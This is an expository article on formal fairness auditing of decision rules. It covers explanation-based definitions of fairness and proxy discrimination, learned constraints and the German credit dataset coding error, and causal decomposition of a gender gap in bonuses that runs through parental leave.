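Under a simpler rule, the agency would approve a couple only if both parents match the child, so it would still turn away every mixed-race couple. When only the first parent matches the child, the refusal has two explanations, "the second parent does not match the child" and "the parents do not match". Each covers cases that the other does not, so the refusal is existentially but not universally fair. Cooper and Bousdira think that existential fairness may be too weak here, especially since the agency could use a universally fair rule and approve a couple if at least one parent matches the child. They leave the choice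 between the two standards to people who know the field.

### A home-working rule that never mentions gender

The third example returns to the company that requires women who give birth to take leave both before and after the birth and bars part-time men from taking both. Cooper and Bousdira suppose that employees there may work from home if they recently took prenatal or postnatal leave, unless they work part-time and took both. The rule doesn't mention gender, the only protected attribute. The table gives the outcome and all the prime-implicant explanations for each of the eleven possible cases.

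| Employee | Leave taken | Home working | Prime-implicant explanations | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time woman | Neither | No | No leave of either kind | Universally fair |
| Part-time woman | Neither | No | No leave of either kind; female and part-time | Existentially fair only |
| Full-time woman | Both | Yes | Full-time and prenatal leave; full-time and postnatal leave | Universally fair |
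| Part-time woman | Both | No | Female and part-time | Unfair |
| Full-time man | Neither | No | No leave of either kind | Universally fair |
| Full-time man | Prenatal | Yes | Full-time and prenatal leave; male and prenatal leave | Existentially fair only |
| Full-time man | Postnatal | Yes | Full-time and postnatal leave; male and postnatal leave | Existentially fair only |
| Full-time man | Both | Yes | Full-time and prenatal leave; full-time and postnatal leave; male and prenatal leave; male and postnatal leave | Existentially fair only |
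| Part-time man | Neither | No | No leave of either kind | Universally fair |
| Part-time man | Prenatal | Yes | Male and prenatal leave | Unfair |
| Part-time man | Postnatal | Yes | Male and postnatal leave | Unfair |

"Part-time, with prenatal and postnatal leave" is a sufficient reason for refusing the part-time woman who took both leaves, and it doesn't mention gender. No man can have this combination, so the reason covers only her case. "Female and part-time" covers her case and that of a part-time woman without leave, whom the company also refuses. It therefore strictly subsumes the gender-free reason, which makes the refusal unfair. The same problem works in favor of the two part-time men. "Prenatal but no postnatal leave" guarantees that a man with this record may work from home, but "male and prenatal leave" covers the same cases and also the full-time man who took both leaves.

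It is debatable whether the company treats the part-time woman unfairly. The explanation "female and part-time" groups her with part-time women who took no leave, whom the company refuses because it refuses everyone who took no leave. One could object that two refusals on different grounds don't amount to a refusal on grounds of gender. But the explanation does describe a real barrier, since no part-time woman at this company can work from home, whatever leave she takes, while a part-time man can if he takes either kind of leave.

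The verdicts also depend on which leaves the company lets men take. Suppose it lets part-time men take both leaves and keeps the home-working rule. A part-time man who takes both may not work from home, just like the woman with the same record. "Part-time, with both leaves" now covers men as well as women, so "female and part-time" no longer subsumes it, and the refusal of the woman becomes existentially fair. The permissions for the two part-time men become universally fair because "male and prenatal leave" and "male and postnatal leave" no longer guarantee home working. All three unfair verdicts disappear, although the rule and the three employees' records are unchanged.

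### A stricter view of proxies

Sonna and Grastien also deal with reasons that omit gender but apply to only one gender, and they don't use coverage. They call a sufficient reason a factor of proxy discrimination if it omits the protected attribute but everyone it applies to has the same value of that attribute. They count a decision as biased if each of its reasons either names the protected attribute or is such a factor. For the part-time woman who took both leaves, this definition gives the same result as Cooper and Bousdira's, because "part-time, with both leaves" applies only to women.

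The two definitions give different results for the adoption agency that approves a couple only if both parents match the child. When only possible cases are considered, the approval has three sufficient reasons, each combining two of the three matches (each parent with the child, and the parents with each other). All three reasons cover the same single case, so none strictly subsumes another. Cooper and Bousdira would call the approval existentially fair because one of the reasons is "both parents match the child". By Sonna and Grastien's definition it is biased, since parents who both match the child always match each other.

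Sonna and Grastien's stricter definition of bias covers so many decisions that they don't treat bias as proof of unfairness. In an example based on German credit data, a program rates a man called Yahya a good risk. The explanation for the rating omits gender but includes being single and wanting the loan for a car. No single woman in the data borrowed to buy a car, so the decision is biased under their definition. Sonna and Grastien then look for a counterpart explanation that shows the same ability to repay but applies to women. It leads to the same rating, so they conclude that the decision is fair.

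Someone has to decide which facts about a woman are equivalent to which facts about a man, as in the methods that adjust other attributes along with gender. The constraint is also questionable, because a single woman can borrow to buy a car.

### When comparing possible cases is enough

In the notation for the plain test, a rule passes the constrained unawareness test if *κ*(*p*, *u*) = *κ*(*p*′, *u*) whenever (*p*, *u*) and (*p*′, *u*) are both possible. Cooper and Bousdira show that a rule passes this test exactly when one could assign outcomes to the impossible cases so that it passes the plain test.

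Every universally fair rule is existentially fair, and every existentially fair rule passes the constrained unawareness test, but neither converse holds. The home-working rule passes the test and still produces three unfair decisions. In a more extreme example, people have a protected attribute exactly when they have one, but not both, of two unprotected attributes. A rule that copies the protected attribute passes because the test compares people who share their unprotected attributes and differ in the protected one, and no such pair is possible.

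Cooper and Bousdira's main theorem is that universal fairness, existential fairness and the constrained unawareness test give the same result for every rule if no constraint links protected to unprotected attributes.

To see why, suppose a rule passes the test and "female and met her goals" is a prime-implicant explanation for some woman's bonus. Giving her protected attributes to any man who met his goals, and changing nothing else, produces a possible person, because no constraint ties the protected attributes to the rest. This person is female and met her goals, so by the explanation she gets the bonus. She differs from the man only in protected attributes, so by the test he gets it too. Meeting the goals is therefore enough for a bonus and "female" is superfluous, which contradicts the minimality of the explanation. The argument fails when the man is on a leave that only men can take,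 because changing his gender would produce an impossible person.

An auditor who judges a decision by its reasons must still take real-world constraints into account. For example, a rule might pay a bonus to employees who met their goals and are either female or not pregnant. Sex and pregnancy are both protected attributes, and they are linked because only women can be pregnant. Everyone therefore meets the second condition, and the rule rewards only meeting goals. If the auditor ignores this link, the only explanation for a pregnant woman's bonus appears to be that she is female and met her goals.

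Links among unprotected attributes do less damage. They never affect whether a decision has a fair explanation, but they can add an unfair one. Suppose a rule favours people with exactly one spouse and men with none. Since the law allows at most one spouse, every man qualifies, so "male" becomes a second explanation, alongside "has one spouse", for favouring a married man.

When constraints link protected and unprotected attributes, Cooper and Bousdira use a weaker condition called looseness. The constraints are loose for a person if none of that person's protected attributes strictly subsumes all the unprotected ones taken together. Looseness fails, for example, when the unprotected attributes reveal the person's gender but other people of that gender have different unprotected attributes. If the constraints are loose for a person and the rule passes the constrained unawareness test for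 that person, the decision is existentially fair.

Looseness depends only on the constraints, so an auditor can check it before seeing any decision rule. At the home-working company, the constraints are loose in the six of the eleven cases where the other gender can have the same hours and leave. The constrained unawareness test is enough to judge these six, but the other five, including the three unfair decisions, need further analysis. In the 200-employee firm, the constraints are loose for the 190 people who took no leave but not for the ten women who did, so the test is least adequate for the employees most likely to complain about how the firm treats leave.

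### How hard the tests are to run

Thirty yes-or-no attributes allow about a billion combinations, so a computer can't always check every case. Cooper and Bousdira ask how hard each test is in the worst case, assuming the auditor knows the rule and can quickly compute its answer for any possible person.

The constrained unawareness test is coNP-complete. If a rule fails, two possible people with the same unprotected attributes and different outcomes are enough to prove it. Checking such a pair is quick, but finding one, or showing that none exists, may take a very long time. "Complete" means that the problem is as hard as any other in which a "no" answer has a short proof that can be checked quickly.

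In practice the auditor can use a satisfiability solver, a program that searches for values that make a logical formula true. The formula describes two people of the kind just mentioned, and one call to the solver either finds such a pair or proves that none exists. The auditor must be able to express the constraints and the decision rule as formulas, which researchers have done for several common types of program, including random forests. *Towards Formal Fairness in Machine Learning* (Ignatiev, Cooper and colleagues, 2020) had already proposed formal reasoning to provide the guarantees that earlier work on fairness lacked.

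Tests based on reasons appear harder because they require comparing each reason with its rivals. To show that a decision is existentially fair, one must show that there is a reason without protected attributes such that, for every possible case and every rival reason, there is a further case that rules out the rival. Computer scientists rank such problems in the polynomial hierarchy by how often "there is" and "for every" alternate. Problems in coNP are on the first level, and each alternation adds a level.

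| Question | Level of the hierarchy |
|---|---|
| Does the rule pass the constrained unawareness test? | First (exact) |
| Are the constraints loose? | Second, at most |
| Is one decision existentially fair, or universally fair? | Third, at most |
| Is the whole rule universally fair? | Third, at most |
| Is the whole rule existentially fair? | Fourth, at most |

All of these results except the first are upper bounds on difficulty. Cooper and Bousdira leave open whether finding a fair or an unfair explanation for a single decision is as hard as the third level allows, so a faster method may exist. An auditor can already run these tests with solvers built for formulas that alternate "there is" and "for every". Cooper and Amgoud proved that a narrower problem, checking that no other sufficient reason is more general than a given one, is complete for the second level, and therefore as hard as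 any problem there.

The hardest tests are sometimes unnecessary. The test for universal fairness falls to the first level when no constraint links protected and unprotected attributes. The test for existential fairness also falls to that level when the constraints are loose for everyone.

Cooper and Bousdira report no experiments. Their examples have two to four attributes, few enough to work through by hand, and they concede that the high complexity makes their definitions "difficult to apply". The paper does not establish how often the three definitions would disagree about a real employer's rule, or how long a solver would take to check whether they do.

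### Learning the constraints from data

All these definitions require a list of constraints. Statutes and company policies supply some, and software can look for others in the data. In *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022) present a program that searches a dataset for if-then rules without exceptions. In the Adult census records, for example, it can find the rule that every husband is married. Across 62 datasets they prepared from 24 public ones, the rules held on average for about 99% of records not used to find them.

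Using the rules can make explanations much shorter. In one dataset, the shortest sufficient reason for a decision averaged 7.46 attributes without the rules and 3.65 with them. The program also lists the rules each explanation relies on, so a person can reject an explanation that depends on an implausible rule.

A rule that holds for 99% of new records may be accurate enough to shorten an explanation, but using it to judge fairness is risky. At the home-working company, for example, one part-time man with both leaves was enough to overturn three verdicts.

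Cooper and Amgoud describe a faster method that has the same weakness. It looks for reasons in a sample of records and treats everyone outside the sample as impossible. Its running time grows only with the square of the number of records and the square of the number of attributes, and it works even if the auditor can't see inside the program. But the reasons it finds may contradict one another. For example, from a sample containing a mouse and an eagle, one might conclude that giving milk guarantees that an animal is a mammal and that laying eggs guarantees that it isn't, but a platypus gives milk and lays eggs.

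Personnel files have similar gaps. If no man at a Japanese firm has yet taken a year of childcare leave, the method treats a man taking that leave as impossible, although the law allows it.

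## Rules that mention leave but not gender

A rule that doesn't mention gender can deny a bonus only to women. Suppose a firm with 100 men and 100 women pays a bonus to everyone except those who took a three-month leave, which the law reserves for women. If ten women took the leave, the firm pays all the men and the other 90 women.

### Ten refusals, all to women

Under a rule of thumb in US federal guidelines from 1978, a selection rate below four fifths of the most successful group's rate generally counts as evidence that a procedure works against the less successful group. At this firm the rates are 100% for men and 90% for women, a ratio of 0.9, so the bonus rule passes.

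The refusals look much more suspicious, because ten names drawn by lot would all be women only about once in 1,300 draws. The bonus rule still satisfies the four-fifths rule because most of the firm's women took no leave and got the bonus. It would fail if more than 20 of the 100 women had taken the leave, even though the firm would be treating each of them exactly as it treats the ten now.

The result also depends on which employees the auditor counts. Suppose the ten women are the firm's only new mothers and ten of the men are new fathers. Among new parents, the firm pays all ten men and none of the ten women.

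### The eight possible rules

A bonus rule at this firm must cover three groups: men, women who took no leave and women who took leave. Each group either gets the bonus or doesn't, so there are eight possible rules. Cooper and Bousdira discuss only the rule that gives the bonus only to men. The verdicts below on the other seven come from applying their definitions to each rule.

| Who gets the bonus | Men paid | Women paid | Constrained unawareness test | Employees whose decision has no fair explanation |
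|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | 0% | Pass | None |
| Everyone | 100% | 100% | Pass | None |
| Only employees without leave | 100% | 90% | Pass | None |
| Only employees with leave | 0% | 10% | Pass | None |
| Only men | 100% | 0% | Fail | All |
| Only women | 0% | 100% | Fail | All |
| Only women without leave | 0% | 90% | Fail | Men and women without leave |
| Everyone except women without leave | 100% | 10% | Fail | Men and women without leave |

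The constrained unawareness test makes only one comparison, between a man and a woman who both took no leave. Four of the eight rules treat these two alike and therefore pass. All the explanations these four rules produce are fair, so the rules are also universally fair. Cooper and Bousdira's theorems do not guarantee this agreement between the tests, because the constraints are not loose for the women who took leave, but the tests agree on all eight rules in this small example.

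The rule that penalises leave is therefore universally fair. The only sufficient reason for refusing one of the ten women is that she took the leave. "Female" is not sufficient, because the firm pays 90 other women. If the firm paid only men, "female" would be the broader sufficient reason and the same refusal would be unfair. The verdict on the ten women depends on how the firm treats their 90 colleagues. That is reasonable if the question is whether gender alone decided the outcome, but it does not help the ten women.

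These definitions also ignore which outcome people prefer. Swapping "bonus" and "no bonus" throughout a rule would not change their verdicts, so they treat a penalty for taking leave and a benefit for taking it as equally fair. The four-fifths rule does distinguish between them, though perhaps not as one would hope. At this firm, a penalty that falls only on mothers passes the four-fifths rule. If the firm instead pays the bonus only to employees who took the leave, 0% of men and 10% of women receive it, so a benefit that reaches only mothers fails.

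### Reasons that apply only to women

Sonna and Grastien would call both the penalty and the benefit biased. Their analysis starts from a definition of a proxy variable. Let *K* be the constraints, *p* the protected attribute and *q* another attribute. Then *q* is a proxy for *p* if there is some context *Φ*, a condition that mentions neither of them, such that:

- *K* and *Φ* do not by themselves settle the value of *p*;
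- *K*, *Φ* and a particular value of *q* together do settle it;
- somebody could satisfy *K* and *Φ* and have that value of *q*.

Leave meets this definition at the 200-employee firm without any special context, because any employee who has taken it must be a woman. Other attributes are proxies only in certain contexts. At the company with the home-working rule, part-time work alone doesn't indicate gender, but among employees who took leave both before and after a birth, those who work part-time must be women. Sonna and Grastien prove that a proxy can exist only if the constraints mention the protected attribute, so any finding of proxy discrimination depends on at least one constraint about gender.

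The refusals of the ten women are biased under Sonna and Grastien's definition because the only sufficient reason for them, "took the leave", applies only to women. If the firm instead paid the bonus only to women returning from leave, to make up for the raises they missed, those decisions would also be biased, because the reason would be the same and only the outcome would differ.

Of the eight rules, only "nobody" and "everyone" are free of bias by this definition. Every other rule needs a reason for how it treats a woman who took the leave, and the firm's file records only her gender and her leave. A bonus for meeting the year's goals would not have this problem, because men can meet their goals too.

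An auditor who protected leave as well as gender would reach the same eight verdicts using Cooper and Bousdira's definitions. No unprotected attribute would remain to explain a difference in treatment, so only the two rules that treat everyone alike would pass. Cooper and Bousdira find it natural to protect maternity leave, so the two pairs of researchers disagree less than their verdicts on the leave penalty suggest.

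Sonna and Grastien don't treat bias as proof of unfairness, and even argue that a fair decision may have to rely on gender or a proxy, because the same suitability can show up differently in women's and men's records. But their test of fairness, which compares a person with an equally suitable counterpart of the other gender, doesn't separate the penalty from the benefit either. The men in the firm's file are all alike, so the counterpart of a woman who took the leave has to be one of them. Only he gets the bonus under the penalty, and only she gets it under the benefit, so both decisions fail the test. If the file also recorded long absences for illness, the auditor could instead compare her with a man who had been away for three months, and the verdict would depend on whether the firm gives him the bonus. Lawyers and philosophers also distinguish a penalty from a benefit on grounds that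 the file doesn't record.

### When men may take the leave

All these verdicts assume that only women can take the leave. Under that assumption, a rule that refuses the bonus to "anyone who took the leave" gives the same outcome for every possible employee as one that refuses it to "women who took the leave". If the legislature opened the leave to men, the outcomes would differ, because only the first, gender-neutral rule would refuse the bonus to a man who took the leave.

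| Wording of the rule | Who may take leave | Cooper and Bousdira's verdict | Sonna and Grastien's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus for anyone who took the leave | Women only | Universally fair | Biased |
| No bonus for anyone who took the leave | Women and men | Universally fair | Not biased |
| No bonus for women who took the leave | Women only | Universally fair | Biased |
| No bonus for women who took the leave | Women and men | Unfair to those who took the leave | Biased |

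An auditor who still used the old constraint after the reform would make a different mistake under each definition. Under Cooper and Bousdira's definition, the auditor would approve a rule that openly treats women worse than men with the same record. Under Sonna and Grastien's, the auditor would still call the neutral rule biased, although its reason for refusing a bonus now applies to both sexes.

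It is debatable whether that last verdict should change. It changes if a man could take the leave, even if none does, so all ten employees without a bonus might still be women. For Sonna and Grastien, even a small minority of men makes the reason acceptable. In Austria, where men are at most 5% of those who use paid parental leave, a penalty for using it would not be proxy discrimination under this definition.

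If a rule fails the constrained unawareness test, deleting a false constraint doesn't change the result, because both people in the counterexample remain possible. If the rule passes, deleting the constraint may change the result by adding a pair of people whom the rule treats differently. The test can therefore miss discrimination when a constraint excludes real people.

When verdicts are based on reasons, letting men take leave can either remove unfair verdicts or create them. It removes three at the home-working company, when part-time men can take both leaves, and creates some at the 200-employee firm, for the rule that names women.

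### Finding constraints in the records

An auditor can look up a statute on parental leave. One option for finding unwritten constraints is the program by Yu and colleagues, which extracts if-then rules from a dataset.

The program first deletes the outcome column. It then takes each remaining attribute in turn and selects one of its values, such as "husband", to predict. A MaxSAT solver, which is software that satisfies every mandatory constraint and as many optional ones as possible, searches for if-then rules that predict this value. The mandatory constraints exclude any rule that has an exception in the records, and the optional ones favor short rules. The solver returns one rule at a time, with no unnecessary conditions, until it finds no more or reaches the user's limit.

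Yu and colleagues give an example using six simplified records from the Adult census data. The program finds that anyone who is married and male is a husband. This is logically equivalent to "anyone who is married and not a husband is female" and to "any man who is not a husband is not married". The program keeps one version and blocks the duplicates, which saves a lot of time. The version that ends in "female" matters most for a fairness audit because it shows how to infer gender from other attributes.

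Yu and colleagues usually limited the rules to five attributes. With this limit, the program found an average of 1,964 rules per dataset and finished within 30 seconds for 59 of the 62 datasets. Few auditors would read that many rules one by one, so the rules need to be reliable without a human check.

The average accuracy of 99% on new records is weaker evidence than it seems, because Yu and colleagues measured accuracy over all the test records, including those that don't meet a rule's "if" condition and so can't violate the rule. If 1,000 new personnel records included 50 people who took leave, ten of them men, the rule "if someone took leave, she is a woman" would have ten exceptions and be 99% accurate, but it would be wrong about a fifth of the people who took leave. An auditor should divide the exceptions by 50 instead of 1,000.

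Even a rule with no exceptions may be based on too few cases. All ten people who took the leave at the 200-employee firm are women. If a quarter of leave-takers in the country were men, ten chosen at random would still all be women about 6% of the time, so the firm's records alone are not enough to conclude that men cannot take the leave. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that exact rules make sense only if the data is "extensive and trustworthy", and they suggest testing the rules on more records where available.

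### Single women in the German credit data

From the German credit data, Sonna and Grastien learned the constraint that any single person borrowing for a car must be a man. Their verdict that Yahya's good credit rating is biased depends on this constraint. The full explanation for his rating is that he is older than the median borrower, has savings outside the most common bracket, has a loan no longer than the median, is single and is buying a car.

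The data describes 1,000 loans that a bank in southern Germany made between 1973 and 1975. It is one of the three datasets fairness researchers use most, according to the survey *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022). One column combines sex and marital status, and a separate table explains its codes. In 2019 the statistician Ulrike Grömping reported that the commonly used table was wrong. The corrected version, UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), warns of "severe errors" in the old coding.

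The table below compares the labels. The numbers of people come from mlr-org's *Train Predict Evaluate Basics Solution* (2025), a programming exercise that uses the corrected data.

| Old label | Corrected label | People |
|---|---|---|
| Single man | Married or widowed man | 548 |
| Divorced, separated or married woman | Woman who is not single, or single man | 310 |
| Married or widowed man | Single woman | 92 |
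| Divorced or separated man | Divorced or separated man | 50 |
| Single woman | (code not in use) | 0 |

The old table includes a code for single women, but none of the 1,000 records uses it. Under the old labels, no single woman borrowed for a car because the data included no single women, so the rule's condition about cars is unnecessary. A program that looks for minimal rules, like the one by Yu and colleagues, would have returned the shorter rule "if single, then male", and a reader might have noticed sooner that something was wrong.

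Under the corrected labels, the data include 92 single women, all of whom were labelled as married or widowed men in the old file. At least one of them borrowed for a car, which is enough to refute the constraint. She is the 44th record in the old file, a 24-year-old with a 30-month loan. Grömping's correction also changed the labels for the purpose of the loans, but this one is a car loan under both versions.

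Without the constraint, Yahya's explanation applies to women as well as men. It is no longer a factor of proxy discrimination, and the decision is no longer biased. The program and Yahya's record are the same in both cases.

However, nobody can simply repeat the analysis with the correct genders, because one code covers both single men and women who are not single. The data could include between 92 and 402 women, not counting widows, because the code table has no female category for them. The 548 people originally labelled as single men were actually married or widowed, so what a program learned from those labels applies to a different group from the one named.

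The error affects other fairness studies too. *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (2022) counts 310 women and 690 men, of whom 109 and 191 defaulted. These counts imply default rates of 35% for women and 28% for men. But the group labelled women includes an unknown number of single men, and the group labelled men includes all 92 single women, so the figures do not measure a difference between the sexes. *First-See-Then-Design* (2026) derives gender from the same column, more than six years after the correction. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* calls experiments that extract sex from this data "noisy at best", which seems too mild when the analysis depends on whether a single exception exists.

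### Checking a constraint

Simple counts would have exposed some of these errors. The old labels imply that a German bank lent to 1,000 people without lending to any single women. They also reverse the column for foreign workers, so 963 of the borrowers appear to be foreign workers instead of 37. Even an auditor who knows little about the bank can see that these totals are implausible.

It also helps to estimate how many exceptions there would be if the constraint were false. In the corrected data, 284 of the 1,000 loans are for cars. If single women borrowed for cars as often as everyone else, there would be about 26 car loans among the 92 single women, so finding none would be strong evidence of a real pattern. Under the old labels there are no single women, so the expected number is zero and finding no exceptions is not evidence of a pattern.

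An auditor should also check every person in the analysis against the constraints. Sonna and Grastien use an applicant called Hawa, who is female, single and borrowing for a car, to demonstrate how to compute an explanation. Their own constraint rules out such an applicant. The demonstration doesn't use the constraint, so it remains valid, but a program that checked each example against the constraints would have found the conflict.

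The most direct check is to delete a constraint and see whether the verdict changes. Yu and colleagues have a procedure of this kind for explanations. It first tests whether an explanation guarantees the outcome without any constraints. If it doesn't, the procedure goes through the constraints one at a time and discards each one that isn't needed for that guarantee.

This procedure can miss constraints that matter to a fairness audit. At the 200-employee firm, "took the leave" guarantees a refusal under the leave penalty whether or not men can take leave, so under this procedure the explanation would appear to need no constraints. But Sonna and Grastien's verdict that the refusal is biased depends entirely on the constraint that only women can take leave. The auditor therefore has to repeat the fairness test itself after each deletion. When the finding is proxy discrimination, it makes sense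 to begin with the constraints that mention gender, since there could be no proxy without them.

Deleting constraints one at a time can still miss a problem. Suppose the list contains both "if single, then male" and "if single and borrowing for a car, then male". Deleting either one leaves Yahya's rating biased, because the other still excludes single women who borrow for cars. Both come from the same faulty column, so the auditor should delete them together. Grouping constraints by source (a statute, a company policy or a column of data) makes it easier to see which ones would be wrong together.

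A constraint can also describe the records accurately and still be unsuitable for judging the people who produced them. The German data covers only applicants who received a loan. Suppose a bank refused car loans to all single women and kept records only of the loans it made. From those records, a program could extract the perfectly accurate rule that no single woman has a car loan. If an auditor then treated single women with car loans as impossible, the constrained unawareness test would never compare them with single men, and the bank's discrimination would help it pass. An employer that pressured men not to take leave could benefit in the same way. The auditor therefore needs to find out whether the decision-maker could have caused the gap in the data before adopting a constraint.

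A constraint that comes from a statute needs to be stated with the place and date at which it applies. Once a country opens a leave to fathers, a man who has taken it is a possible case, even if no man at the firm has yet applied. An auditor can then run the firm's program on such a man and on a woman with the same record. A difference between the two results would be a counterexample under the constrained unawareness test.

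## Tracing the effect of gender through leave

A constraint such as "anyone who took the leave is a woman" specifies which combinations of attributes can occur, but not why. A causal model also specifies which attributes influence which. In this case, being a woman makes the leave possible, and taking it may then cause an employee to lose the bonus. With such a model, an analyst can ask how much of the gap between men's and women's bonuses arises through leave and how much arises in other ways.

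### A graph with three nodes

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to those it directly influences. The graph for the firm with 200 employees needs only nodes for gender, leave and bonus. One arrow runs from gender to leave, because the law lets only women take it. A second runs from leave to bonus, and a third runs directly from gender to bonus. Leave is a mediator because gender can affect the bonus through it.

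Plečko and Bareinboim (2022) explain in *Causal Fairness Analysis* that an analyst makes assumptions by leaving arrows out of a causal diagram. An arrow from gender to the bonus only allows for a direct influence, which may turn out to be zero. Leaving out that arrow rules out direct discrimination before the analyst has looked at any data.

Each variable also has an equation, as in counterfactual situation testing, so the analyst can set a woman's gender to "man" and recalculate her leave and her bonus. Some critics doubt that gender is something one can set in this way.

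### Total, direct and indirect effects

Let *Y*(w) be 1 if an employee would get the bonus as a woman and 0 if not, and let *Y*(m) be the same for that employee as a man. *L*(w) and *L*(m) are the leave the employee would take in each case. *Y*(w, *L*(m)) is a mixture: the bonus the employee would get as a woman who took only the leave she would have taken as a man. Writing E for the average over employees, Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, give these definitions:

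- total effect = E[*Y*(w)] − E[*Y*(m)]
- direct effect = E[*Y*(w, *L*(m))] − E[*Y*(m)]
- indirect effect = E[*Y*(w)] − E[*Y*(w, *L*(m))]

The direct effect is the change in the outcome when gender changes from man to woman but leave stays as it would have been for a man. The indirect effect is the change in the outcome when gender stays at "woman" but leave changes from what it would have been for a man to what it would be for a woman. The two effects add up to the total effect because the outcome for a woman with the leave she would have taken as a man appears in both and cancels.

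The definition of the direct effect follows *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013), which dates from 2001. Pearl based it on a 1996 US ruling in which the court asked whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race or sex and "everything else had been the same". He calls this effect "natural" because each person keeps the leave they would have taken anyway. A "controlled" direct effect instead fixes leave at one value for everybody, for instance by comparing men and women who took none.

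Pearl defines the indirect effect in the opposite order, keeping gender at "man" and changing only the leave, which gives E[*Y*(m, *L*(w))] − E[*Y*(m)]. The two versions agree if leave has the same effect on men and women, but not in general. When only women can take the leave, whether the indirect effect can be calculated depends on which version is used.

### A ten-point gap

Suppose the firm's managers award bonuses case by case, with the following chances.

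| Group | Employees | Chance of a bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 100 | 0.80 |
| Women without leave | 90 | 0.75 |
| Women who took the leave | 10 | 0.25 |

The average for women is 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.70, so they are 10 percentage points behind men.

If nothing outside the graph influences two of its three variables at once, the analyst can replace the hypothetical outcomes with averages for real groups. With *ℓ* standing for either value of leave, the formulas become

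direct effect = Σ [E(*Y* | w, *ℓ*) − E(*Y* | m, *ℓ*)] P(*ℓ* | m)

indirect effect = Σ E(*Y* | w, *ℓ*) [P(*ℓ* | w) − P(*ℓ* | m)]

where each sum runs over "leave" and "no leave". No man takes the leave, so only the "no leave" term counts in the first sum, and the direct effect is 0.75 − 0.80 = −0.05. The indirect effect is 0.75 × (0.90 − 1) + 0.25 × (0.10 − 0) = −0.05. Women therefore lose five points directly and five through leave.

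The second calculation compares the actual average for women, 0.70, with the 0.75 they would have if none of them took leave. It uses no information about men's bonuses.

An auditor would have to estimate these chances from actual decisions. After one round of bonuses, the 95% margin of error would be about plus or minus 12 percentage points for the direct effect and 3 for the indirect effect. With one year's records, the auditor could show fairly clearly that women lose something through leave, but could not establish that the firm also treats women worse directly.

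The assumption about outside influences, which statisticians call "no confounding", is also hard to meet. If women in junior posts take leave more often and junior staff get fewer bonuses anyway, the 50-point difference between the two groups of women is partly due to seniority. Nabi and Shpitser use invented data on criminal convictions and hiring to show how badly a common cause can mislead. In their data, employers hire 5.95% of applicants with a conviction and 5.15% of those without, so a conviction seems to do no harm. But most people with convictions are men, whom these employers prefer. If convictions were assigned at random, employers would hire 3.5% of applicants with a conviction and 12.5% of those without.

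Randomising leave would remove this problem but would not be enough to measure the natural effects, because they depend on what leave the same person would take as a man and as a woman, and nobody can observe both. The formulas are therefore valid only if we also assume that the leave a person would take as a man is unrelated to how the firm would respond if that person took leave as a woman.

### The missing man on leave

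Pearl's order requires the average bonus men would get if they took as much leave as women do. Let *q* be the chance of a bonus for a man on leave. Then E[*Y*(m, *L*(w))] = 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × *q*, but the firm has no men on leave from whom to estimate *q*. The total gap is still 10 points, but the part that runs through leave could vary widely depending on *q*.

| Chance of a bonus for a man on leave (*q*) | Direct part of the gap | Part through leave |
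|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 points | 8 points |
| 0.30 | 5 points | 5 points |
| 0.80 | 10 points | 0 points |
| 1 | 12 points | −2 points |

More data from the same firm would not narrow the range. Only the first order of decomposition works under the strict constraint. Its result matches the second's only if *q* is 0.30, which would mean that leave causes the same 50-point drop for men as for women.

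The two orders also measure different effects. The order that works measures how much men would lose if the firm treated them as women while they still took no leave. A woman who took the leave would rather know how the firm would have treated a man with her record, and the answer is *q*.

This limitation can hide discrimination. If the firm refuses the bonus only to the ten women who took the leave, the order that can be computed gives a direct effect of zero and an indirect effect of ten points. It gives the same result whether or not managers would also refuse a man on leave. In the reverse order, the whole gap would be indirect if they would refuse him and direct if they wouldn't, but nobody can compute that order. An "indirect effect" calculated under a strict constraint may therefore include a penalty that managers would not apply to a man.

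An analyst can easily miss this problem. Many papers on fairness take women as the starting point and men as the comparison, so their direct effect requires an estimate for men with women's leave. The data contain no such men, but regression software will usually produce a number for them by extrapolating from everyone else. Taking men as the starting point avoids this extrapolation.

The absence of men on leave also raises a logical problem. A standard causal model lets one set its variables to any combination of values, including gender to "man" and leave to "yes". In *Causal Models with Constraints*, Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock (2023) object that some combinations make no sense. Total cholesterol, for example, cannot be lower than the sum of its parts. They add a list of permitted states to the model and evaluate hypothetical claims only in those states. If no permitted state includes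 a man on leave, every claim about such a man is vacuously true, including both "a man on leave would get the bonus" and "a man on leave would be refused". Finding both true at least warns the analyst that the model contains no answer.

An analyst can represent a statute as an equation ("men take no leave") or as a constraint. The equation describes a mechanism that an intervention can override, so a man on leave is someone who would exist under a different law, whereas the constraint rules him out. The equation seems better for leave because legislatures do change who may take it. A constraint fits better when the link between attributes follows from the meaning of the terms, as with separate "male" and "female" columns.

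### Two fathers take leave

If the law changes and two of the 100 men take the leave, each with a 0.30 chance of a bonus, the average chance for men falls to 0.98 × 0.80 + 0.02 × 0.30 = 0.79, and the gap shrinks to nine points. Both orders of decomposition can now be computed, and each gives a direct effect of five points and an effect through leave of four. The gap is smaller because two men's chances of a bonus fell, while no woman's chance improved.

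These figures use the true chances, which an auditor does not know. An auditor who observes two men will see zero, one or two bonuses, and so will estimate *q* at 0, 0.5 or 1. The table shows the decomposition for each estimate if the auditor knows all the other chances exactly.

| Bonuses for the two men | Probability | First order: direct / through leave | Reverse order: direct / through leave |
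|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 4.4 / 4.0 points | 2.0 / 6.4 points |
| One | 42% | 5.4 / 4.0 points | 7.0 / 2.4 points |
| Two | 9% | 6.4 / 4.0 points | 12.0 / −1.6 points |

The first order gives the two men a weight of only 2%, so its result barely depends on them. In the reverse order, they represent all the men who would be on leave if men took it as often as women, and changing the decision about one of them moves the direct effect by five points. Opening the leave to fathers makes the reverse order possible in principle, but it becomes reliable only when many more fathers take leave.

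### Would she have got the bonus as a man?

Group-level effects can hide effects on individuals. In *Counterfactual Fairness*, Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) call a prediction or decision counterfactually fair if, for every individual, each outcome would have been just as likely had their protected attribute been different. To check this, they hold a person's background factors fixed and recalculate whatever the protected attribute affects, as in counterfactual situation testing.

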